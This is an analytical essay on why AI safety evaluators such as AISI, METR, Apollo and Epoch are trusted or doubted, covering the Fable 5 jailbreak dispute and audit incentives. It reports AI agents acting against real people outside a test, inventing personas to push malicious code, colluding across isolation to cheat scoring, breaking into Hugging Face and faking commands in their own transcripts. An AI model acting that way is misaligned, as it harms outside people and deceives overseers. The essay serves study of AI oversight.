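Estimates from other organisations are a better check on bias. Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In July, AISI found that V4 and another recent open-weight model matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. These figures measure different things, but all exceed the two months that DeepSeek's figures imply.

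Epoch has no duty to promote American technology, so a reader who rejects CAISI's estimate of eight months as propaganda also needs to explain Epoch's estimate of seven. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both organisations use public benchmarks and similar statistics, so they could share some errors.

The loudest reactions to the 2025 report seem to have reflected people's interests. The department that runs CAISI praised it, and a developer who depends on open models sharply criticised it. Neither reaction is much evidence of whether the measurements were right. For the 2026 report, CAISI fixed its benchmarks in advance and checked its setup against DeepSeek's own result, which gave sceptics more to examine.

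### A British test and an American order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They were the same underlying model, but Fable had stronger safeguards and was open to the public, while only selected cyber defenders could use Mythos. Fable's safeguards passed questions about risky subjects, such as hacking or biology, to a less capable model.

*Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic told customers AISI had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. A universal jailbreak defeats a model's safeguards for almost any request. Anthropic admitted that preventing them completely was probably impossible. An unnamed source told The Verge that the Commerce Department had also tested the model before release and raised no concern.

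Two days after the release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly warned US officials that the safeguards could fail. On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Officials gave several reasons for the order. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, they say Amazon's experts had got past Fable's safeguards and Anthropic had not taken the government's concerns seriously. Fox adds that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to access Mythos's full hacking abilities. An official also told Axios that the government had asked Anthropic to delay the release.

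Anthropic said it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. It had reviewed a report that it believed was behind the order and concluded that other public models could already do what the report demonstrated. A source close to the company told Fox that officials gave no details in their first call and wanted Fable taken down within 90 minutes. The source denied that Anthropic had refused to fix anything.

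In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether Kessler's bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler named CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. S&P Global's account of the hearing includes no CAISI finding about Fable.

It is therefore unclear whether CAISI reproduced the jailbreak or relied on Amazon's description of it. Outsiders also don't know how much the jailbreak let users do, or whether officials had evidence that Anthropic never saw. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* raises the possibility that officials were worried about a group linked to China.

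The reasons for the dispute's end were no clearer. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore some trusted partners' access to Mythos, citing "significant progress". *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that nobody outside the talks knew what Anthropic had done to satisfy officials. The department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June.

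### Why AISI's name did not settle the matter

AISI's result and Amazon's warning could both have been correct. Failing to find a universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours is some evidence that none was easy to find, but it does not rule out a narrow one. Even if Amazon's jailbreak opened up all of the model's hacking abilities, AISI could have tested carefully and missed it. A working demonstration should outweigh a long search that found nothing, whoever did the search.

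Jassy's position may have made the warning more convincing. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, which gave it a financial reason to keep quiet, although it also builds its own AI models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the jailbreak minor.

Officials may also have remembered Anthropic's own warnings. In April, the company had kept an earlier Mythos model from the public and warned that the consequences of releasing it "could be severe". Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, argues that Anthropic helped cause the overreaction because the government had listened to its warnings. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed Anthropic's chief executive for fear-mongering, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Officials could reasonably believe the company's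 warnings more than its reassurances because the warnings seemed to go against its interest, although they also advertised a powerful product.

Some observers suspected that the evidence hardly mattered. Anthropic and the Defense Department had been fighting for months over limits on the military use of Anthropic's models, and Albergotti suggested that the order might have been retaliation. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government had no formal test or agreed threshold behind its decision, which made its motive hard to judge. Uren doubts that more data or expert testimony would have changed key officials' minds.

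Retaliation cannot be the only explanation, because the government also got OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. But officials did not publish their evidence, so outsiders had to decide which of two interested parties to believe. In the Verasight survey that month, most Americans said they did not know enough to decide.

The order also affected AISI's ability to check the model again. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that limits on foreign access also restrict AI institutes outside the United States. Anthropic had cited AISI's work as reassurance, but American officials made no exception for the British institute.

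After the order ended, Anthropic promised to show future models to federal authorities before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns, according to Fortune (2026). The company may have concluded that it needed to convince the government that could restrict its products, even with a good test by AISI.

### When AISI's own test went wrong

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. The team found that AI agents in a hacking exercise had been acting against real people on the internet. AISI stopped the tests within an hour and published its first account on 4 August.

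UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. In the worst case, Mythos submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to support it. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

AISI admitted several mistakes. It had deliberately left internet access on and turned off the models' cyber safeguards, but had no system designed to monitor the exercise in real time. The agents' activity had started on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed. Some faulty instructions led the agents to conclude that they could not solve the exercise without going outside it. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and said it had been too slow to reconsider the risks as models improved.

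It promised tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and an independent review by METR. It also began searching about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour, according to The Record.

This statement went against AISI's own interest, so it is some evidence that AISI reports honestly. It is weaker evidence than a completely voluntary disclosure would be, because the story might have come out anyway. A GitHub user had already publicly identified the malicious code, and AISI had to notify GitHub and the people its agents had contacted. AISI also declined to be interviewed by Scientific American for *AI agents went rogue again*.

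### What AISI and Anthropic found in October

In AISI's second investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, published on 23 October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in a simulation to find out why Mythos had attacked. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar problems in models from other companies.

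These simulations suggest that the incident in the August report did not happen only because Mythos mistook real people for simulated ones, although the simulations also took place under test conditions. They therefore addressed an obvious objection to the report, that the incident mainly showed AISI's exercise was confusing.

On the same day, Anthropic published its own investigation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which confirmed that nine of the 43 Mythos runs had affected real people or organisations and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic had a strong incentive to dispute a finding that embarrassed it, so its agreement makes AISI's account much more convincing.

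Newer Claude models behaved better in the recreated exercise, but the two organisations disagreed about why. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the dispute is over whether the models were better trained or had detected that they were in a test. Better training would be good news for Anthropic, but readers cannot settle the question by trusting whichever organisation seems more neutral, because both explanations predict fewer attacks in a test that a model detects.

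### How AISI's standing fared

The incident did not clearly damage AISI's standing with British politicians. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, listed it beside incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in a statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update* (2026). Three days earlier, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, had written to him to ask about safety rules. She asked about OpenAI's incident but did not mention AISI's in that letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). In November, the business committee described AISI as an internationally recognised centre of expertise and wanted the government to strengthen it.

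Ministers had an interest in protecting a body they oversee, and MPs who want stricter AI laws need expert testers to enforce them. AISI's record before the incident could also justify their confidence. The press was less deferential, and Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked whether AISI was still fit for purpose.

Outside experts focused on how AISI had run the test. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that "you just don't test without monitoring". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" and approved of AISI's decision to disclose the incident, but agreed that AISI should have had proper monitoring in place. Both criticised the lack of monitoring, even though Hobbhahn, whose organisation tests models, had more reason than Martin to defend common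 practice among evaluators.

OpenAI also said the test conditions did "not reflect ordinary use". In Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. These points were fair, since AISI had made them itself, but they also helped shift attention from the models to the tester.

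People could doubt AISI's ability to contain a test and still believe its findings. GitHub had records of the activity and Anthropic examined the runs, so the facts of the incident did not depend on AISI's word alone. Most critics accepted those facts and objected to AISI's precautions.

Because labs give AISI access voluntarily, their willingness to keep working with it may matter more than its reputation in Parliament. OpenAI included AISI's unfavourable results in the GPT-6 Astra system card only weeks after the incident. By December, AISI had also tested Astra's successor.

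## Why are independent AI evaluators believed or doubted?

Private evaluators lack AISI's official standing, so people deciding whether to believe them ask who funds them, who works for them and how much the lab let them see. METR, a non-profit evaluator, faced all these questions in 2026 after it investigated a hacking attack by OpenAI's AI agents.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working on ExploitGym, the hacking exercises behind its honeypot test. Some of the exercises were impossible to solve as intended. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to exchange messages, worked together to look for ways to cheat, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

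OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, and they spent six days at its offices. Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk were from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was working for METR under contract. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to find out how OpenAI's software would score them. A few agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

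The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and raw reasoning and over 70,000 messages and files from the board. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the unreleased model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer use that model either.

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. By the end of it, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. METR asked for a more complete set, but OpenAI chose to go ahead without one and let METR describe the gap. On a second visit, METR measured the gap by taking random messages from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. It could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated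 that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

OpenAI then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had, and invited the investigators back. This time they traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the data. They also found that agents had faked some of the commands and results in their own transcripts, which the investigators had missed on the earlier visits. If METR had published after the first visit, the report would have had the same evaluator but far weaker evidence.

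The investigation's scope stayed narrow. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI set the dates. The questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate, or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. METR had published a more ambitious plan for such investigations the day before the agreement. Under that plan, investigators would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's fixes dealt with the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR thought this could take weeks or months, but that a narrower investigation could establish basic facts sooner.

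### What OpenAI kept out of the report

METR was free to describe the terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. METR's private report to OpenAI had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public report to 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures and some details of how it had trained and used the unreleased model. METR marked redactions in the text and stated on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions, though readers cannot check this themselves.

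METR admits in a footnote that it needs good relationships with AI companies and worried that a bad experience would discourage them from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. These concerns "impacted judgment calls" about drafting, editing and redaction, although METR stands by its conclusions. The admission is easy to believe because an evaluator gains little by making it, but it also gives readers reason to suspect that METR softened its wording.

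The size of the data caused a more serious problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads), so the investigators left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made mistakes, including missing a large amount of data in one early analysis. They also often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Sol was itself under investigation, since about 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on it. METR did not catch it lying but could not rule that out.

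Some of METR's findings therefore deserve more confidence than others. OpenAI had acknowledged the attack, and Hugging Face's published timeline matches METR's data on when it ended. The finding that agents rarely tried to hide from humans is much less certain. It relies heavily on Sol's reading of the transcripts, and an evaluator anxious to keep OpenAI's goodwill might not examine such a reassuring result hard enough.

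Some of the criticism was of OpenAI rather than METR. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted outsiders to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and suggested requiring this by law for serious incidents.

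In *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science*, Holz credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for disclosing incidents of this kind but says that nobody outside the labs could have discovered or verified them. This is slightly too strong for the OpenAI case, because Hugging Face had its own records of the attack. But METR could not have seen the agents' reasoning without an invitation.

OpenAI invited METR back in November, including it in a programme of embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside the company. Mowshowitz considers all four organisations in the programme credible. The August report evidently did not end the relationship, but one case is not enough to tell how much criticism OpenAI would tolerate.

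### Objections to METR

By September, AI companies and the White House were discussing who should check AI models, and METR's connections had become an issue. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives thought existing evaluators were too close to the leading labs. Critics also pointed to METR's links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good and has funded much of the research on AI risk. People also move between the labs and METR, as an Anthropic employee had just done.

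The most personal objection concerned one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, who is married to Paul Christiano. Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI. According to the foundation, he also sits on the committee that oversees safety across the company. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. He also advises CAISI, but will take no part there in matters involving OpenAI or in any model evaluations.

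METR first replies that it takes no money from AI labs. It relies on donations and refuses them from employees of the leading AI companies. But it accepts free credits for running the companies' models, and used about $400,000 worth in the OpenAI investigation. Credits used to read OpenAI's own transcripts are hardly a gift, but METR also uses free credits in its general research, so a lab could withdraw something METR values. METR also lists AISI among its funders, and AISI chose METR to review AISI's own testing incident, so that review needs the same scrutiny as a review of a lab.

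Unlike METR, Apollo Research accepts payment from labs for its evaluations. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay for their work. Apollo charges market rates, but its pay does not depend on what it finds, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in a lab out of the relevant work. Charging labs makes Apollo rely less on donors but more on its customers.

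METR's second reply is that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. The appointment was public by 9 September, two weeks after METR published. This is a good answer to the charge that a board member's spouse was investigating OpenAI, but it doesn't establish whether discussions about the seat had already begun.

AI companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a lab are well placed to judge its models. This explains why ties between evaluators and labs are common and why banning them would mean losing some expertise, but it does not show that the ties are harmless.

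METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes in an essay on evaluators' independence, requires METR to write down the full details of a conflict and what the person involved contributed to the assessment. To decide whether the conflict matters, METR must then ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would have "materially less trust" in the result if METR published all this. Under this test, a conflict can matter even if the person was sincere and nobody has proved that they behaved badly.

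The test is, in effect, whether learning of the conflict should lower a reader's estimate of the evaluator's honesty. If Christiano had been on the board during the investigation, the answer would almost certainly have been yes. The appointment came two weeks after publication, so the answer depends on when the discussions began and how much the investigator's judgement shaped the report. The test's main weakness is that METR has to guess what an outsider would think about people its staff know and probably like. The policy's wording also leaves METR to decide how much less trust counts as "materially" less.

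### Funders, colleagues and independence

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) extends these objections to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that promotes independent evaluation. It maps their funders and staff and finds that billionaires who invest in AI companies also give to charities that fund evaluators, and that people move freely between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, the head of the standards group Guidelight used to work for OpenAI and for Longview Philanthropy, whose funds also support METR.

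Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell, and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" funded the evaluators. Most would probably doubt that using a charity as an intermediary made those evaluators independent. Bak-Coleman then applies METR's own test to the whole network and suggests that evaluators may only appear independent.

The essay does not show that any evaluation was biased. It gives no example of a funder or former employer changing a finding, and it does not compare connected evaluators with unconnected ones. Bak-Coleman says the point is the structure and how the public sees it, rather than anyone's behaviour. Experiments on how auditors are paid show that such influence is possible. In medicine, Cochrane could measure the difference a sponsor makes because researchers had published many studies with and without industry money, but nobody has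 a similar set of AI evaluations to compare.

Bak-Coleman does give a reason to discount some findings, but how much to discount them should depend on the finding. Someone close to OpenAI would have a motive to play down the Hugging Face attack, so METR's ties to the company are no reason to doubt that 700 agents took part. A donor who fears AI might prefer an alarming report, which would be a reason for doubt. The oil comparison doesn't cover this possibility, because few people fund research on oil out of fear that it will destroy humanity.

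Ties between evaluators matter more when the evaluators agree. Organisations that share funders, training and assumptions about risk are likely to share some mistakes, so five favourable reports from them are weaker evidence than five from unconnected organisations. A lab that wanted its safety claim to deserve belief would therefore gain more by adding a competent evaluator from outside the network than another from inside it.

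The alternatives also have conflicts of interest. Curi mentions the contractor Booz Allen, which evaluates AI for paying clients, and Elon Musk's suggestion that American and Chinese labs review each other's models. A rival lab would have an interest in finding faults, which would make its warnings less convincing but its reassurance unusually convincing.

### FrontierMath and its funder

People have also changed their minds about an AI evaluation after learning who paid for it. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI launched in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. At about the same time, Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a revised version of its paper, but few people noticed until a LessWrong post drew attention to it in January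 2025.

Epoch then confirmed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on them, and was building a separate set that OpenAI could not see. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement, and that it should have pushed harder to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

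The problems had not changed, but critics now questioned the benchmark and o3's score. Several contributors said they were unsure they would have taken part if they had known. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. This resembles a source-swap experiment, but nobody surveyed opinion before and after, so the number of people who changed their minds is unknown.

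The episode also differs from a source-swap experiment because people learned about OpenAI's funding and its access to the solutions at the same time. The funding concerned the evaluator's identity, while the access concerned rigour, because a model that has trained on the answers can score well without being good at mathematics. Even a reader who did not care about the funding should have trusted the score less. The episode therefore shows that opinion can shift while a test stays the same, but not how much of the shift the funder caused.

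Epoch later tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10%. That does not show that OpenAI cheated in December, because OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power, and Epoch used an updated set of problems. A better check would be to run the same model on problems OpenAI had seen and equally hard ones it had not. If the scores matched, it would matter much less who had paid.

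### Letting readers judge the evidence

Cotra (2026), one of METR's investigators, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions, so that less depends on their own judgement. Outside scientists would still have to trust that METR was not lying, but would not have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions. Cotra has a stake in how people see METR, but the argument can be assessed on its merits.

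Cotra expects three benefits. Labs would learn enough about their competitors' safety practices to copy them, scientists outside the labs could join the discussion about standards, and everyone could see which evaluators were competent. A lab would then find it harder to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator.

Readers can find two problems in METR's message-tracing check at OpenAI without knowing anything about METR. METR says that agents in its transcripts were responsible for "well over 95%" of the relevant messages, and it publishes the sample behind this figure. It traced 99 of the 100 sampled messages to those agents, which is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true share as low as about 94.5%, so the sample alone does not quite support METR's wording. The categories in METR's table also add up to 101 messages instead of 100. Neither problem changes the conclusion much.

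Publishing evidence reduces the need to trust an evaluator's interpretation much more than it reduces the need to trust its selection of evidence. Cotra admits that redactions and limited time prevent full transparency, but believes a careful reader can interpret METR's report about as well as Cotra can. That may be true of the evidence METR printed, but readers cannot see what it left out. They have 30 direct quotations from about 1,300 transcripts, and AI agents did much of the searching for interesting passages. METR did not publish its code or the instructions it gave its AI analysts.

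Evidence can also be read in more than one way. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an investigator calls the incident a major warning shot, possibly the last one, and stresses that this is a personal view. METR kept that judgement out of its report, so a reader can accept the report's facts without sharing the investigator's alarm.

Replacing every evaluator that has a conflict of interest would resolve doubts about independence but not doubts about the science, which are harder to resolve. Cotra points out that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, and that good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on them. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop held by the Brookings Institution, a think tank, and Carnegie Mellon University,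 and concludes that many existing methods are poorly suited to agents that act on their own over long periods. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), written for NPR, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators despite doubts about both the science and the field's independence.

Better access also does not guarantee a useful result, a point made in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). On METR's first visit to OpenAI, the investigators had raw transcripts and helpful staff, but less than a third of the relevant activity. Their access produced good evidence only after they had measured what was missing and obtained it.

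Evaluators disagree about what to do with their access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they try to verify or disprove the developer's specific safety claims. Cotra thinks most of the labs' claims are still too vague for this, and that evaluators should form their own hypotheses and look for evidence. A claim like "better aligned" is hard to disprove, but Apollo's approach might push labs to make more precise claims. It would also make it easier to notice if an evaluator avoided an awkward claim.

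### Two proposed standards

In September 2026, the labs' leaders called for embedded evaluators, and AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out what would make the evaluators' work credible. Over 100 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The table sorts the letter's main demands by whether they concern the evaluator's identity or the rigour of the evaluation.

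| The Forum's condition | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| No ownership by a lab, no other significant business with it, and no pay that depends on the findings | Identity |
| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Identity |
| Several evaluators with relevant expertise and different views | Both |
| Public methods, findings and terms, with limited redactions | Rigour |
| The same access as senior staff who do similar work | Rigour |

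METR's August investigation would have met the conditions on ownership and pay, but not the one on access. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information about its systems. The AI Evaluator Forum would allow redactions only for reasons such as protecting intellectual property, privacy and security, and would limit how long the process could take. The letter would not satisfy Bak-Coleman, because it asks evaluators to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest but sets no limit on their donors' investments in AI or on hiring from labs.

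*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, concentrates more on rigour. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. The levels range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a starting point for developers of advanced AI, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They also want auditors to be independent, but treat this as a separate requirement.

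OpenAI assured METR that it had not redacted the transcripts. METR looked for signs of redaction and found none, but this check would not be enough for the highest level. The levels therefore show how far the findings depend on OpenAI's honesty, which METR's name and lack of lab funding cannot show.

An assurance level is also short enough to fit in a news story. The words "tested by METR at level 2" would give readers some idea of how thorough the test was, which "tested by METR" does not. Readers would still have to trust whoever awarded the level, unless the evidence for it was public. The Forum's conditions on ownership and pay are easier to check because they mostly concern contracts and accounts, but an evaluator could meet them and still do a poor test.

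Both standards mostly cover the conditions for a good evaluation, not whether evaluators turn out to be right. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear way to escalate concerns. If those reports included specific predictions, such as which kinds of misbehaviour a lab's monitoring would miss, outsiders could compare them with later incidents and build a record of how often each evaluator had been right.

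## What does this reward in the way AI labs communicate about safety?

A lab that few people trust can gain more credibility from a respected evaluator's name than from a better test. In the worked example, improving a half-trusted lab's test raised the likelihood ratio of a "safe" report only from 1.77 to 1.93, whereas a trusted evaluator running the original test would have raised it to 5.03. Many labs start with roughly that level of trust. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 59% of the US public and 55% of the experts questioned had little or no confidence that companies would handle AI responsibly.

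### What a lab would do if it only wanted to be believed

Suppose a news story names the evaluator but leaves out the length of the test. Readers have to guess how thorough it was, so a longer test adds nothing to the lab's credibility but makes bad news more likely. If one model in five has a serious hidden problem and one safe model in twenty sets off a false alarm, a test that catches 60% of the serious problems will produce an unfavourable report 16% of the time. A longer test that catches 90% will produce one 22% of the time.

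An AI lab wants to find serious problems before its customers do. If it cared only about its losses and its image, it would test thoroughly in private and publish a less rigorous test by a respected outsider.

A lab would also want to choose its outside evaluator. Suppose it hires three honest evaluators whose tests each catch 90% of dangerous models, with independent errors, and publishes only a favourable report. A dangerous model then has a 27% chance of passing at least one evaluator's tests, compared with 10% if there were only one evaluator. The likelihood ratio of the published report falls from 9.5 to 3.7, so an undecided reader who knew about the selection would be 79% confident that the model is safe, instead of 90%. No evaluator has lied, but someone who sees only the published report cannot tell that anything is missing. Quoting only the favourable parts of one long report has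 a similar effect.

Openness can cost a lab money. Papakonstantinou and colleagues, who want independent certification of AI systems, point out that a company that documents its model's limits gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors a list of its weaknesses. A competitor that publishes little avoids this. Buyers who cannot tell careful companies from careless ones then discount everyone's claims equally. An honest admission may make readers trust the lab more but have less trust in the model it is selling.

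### What three labs do in practice

Labs follow some of these incentives more closely than others. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it told customers that AISI had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. OpenAI's launch-day summary for GPT-6 Astra named none of its outside testers, although Gray Swan had found a clear improvement. A lab seeking as much credibility as possible from its testers' names would have mentioned Gray Swan. OpenAI may have thought that few customers would recognise the firm, or that naming one tester would prompt questions about AISI's less flattering results.

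Labs have largely kept control over who tests their models. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes evaluators as professionals who audit AI systems "on behalf of the companies that create them". *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) attributes this control to companies holding the data, logs and model access that an evaluation needs, which lets them largely decide what it covers, who runs it, who pays and what the public sees.

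The labs' written policies preserve that freedom. The table combines wording that GovAI quotes from three labs' safety policies with METR's on-site work and the evaluations in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*.

| Lab | When it uses outside testers | METR's on-site work by September 2026 | Models METR lists as evaluated, April 2025 to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
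| Anthropic | "as appropriate" | One person for three weeks | Claude 3.7, Claude Opus 5.5 |
| OpenAI | "when available and feasible" | Three people for six days | o3 and o4-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Google DeepMind | "as appropriate" | None reported | None |

Google DeepMind has a partnership with AISI, so METR's list does not show that the company avoids outside testing. But the only evaluation in that period that METR marks as done without company involvement covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download. METR evaluated the American models in partnership with their developers in every case where the list makes the arrangement clear.

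Hosting an evaluator can still be risky for a lab. In March 2026, a METR employee attacked part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. GovAI considers this exercise and the OpenAI investigation valuable but limited, because both involved few people, took little time and covered a narrow range of activity.

A tight limit on time or computing power can make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites an AISI hacking test in which performance rose by up to 59% when the budget increased from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI calls such avoidable limits "a measurement failure" and advises evaluators on how to get the most out of its models. This advice runs against the incentive to keep tests weak, though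 a company that sells capable models also has reasons to dislike low scores. Apollo's three days with Astra may reflect a hurried release more than a wish to hide anything.

The playbook also reports some unfavourable results. AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but cut this to about six after discounting tasks on which the model had cheated. GPT-5.5 showed little sign of deliberately underperforming in Apollo's tests, but in 52% of samples it showed signs of recognising that it was being evaluated. OpenAI publishes bad news from outsiders, then, but mostly in documents read by specialists, who might notice an omission that most readers of a launch page would miss.

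OpenAI's proposed reporting standards would help readers judge rigour more than honesty. Under them, reports would describe the claim, the system tested, the budget and the checks for misleading results. The standards don't cover who chose the evaluator, who paid, or what the lab could remove from the report. OpenAI's playbook also leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment, so it gives readers little help in judging a claim like "better aligned".

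Evaluation reports often leave out the facts that would make an evaluator's name informative. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most reports omitted the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access to the model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* found that none of the lab reports it examined specified what result would have overturned the lab's conclusion about its model's abilities.

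Outsiders cannot see which evaluators a lab turned down or which results it never published, so they cannot tell whether labs pick lenient evaluators or just familiar ones.

### When a company picks its own auditor

Researchers have measured the effect of such arrangements in an industry where they could check the auditors' work. Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and most could hire a private firm to do it. The auditors had good credentials, since each team needed members with relevant degrees and the regulator recertified teams every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

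In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator on 473 plants. The 240 plants in the comparison group kept choosing and paying their auditors. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then repeated 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, a procedure called back-checking. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

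Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The plants responded by reducing their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

Passing an audit could be weak evidence that a plant complied with the limit on particulates, a harmful form of air pollution. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, when 59% did, according to Duflo and colleagues' research summary. Of every 100 plants, 93 passed, and 52 of those were breaking the limit even if every reported violation was real. Learning that a plant had passed would then raise the probability that it complied from 41% to only 44%.

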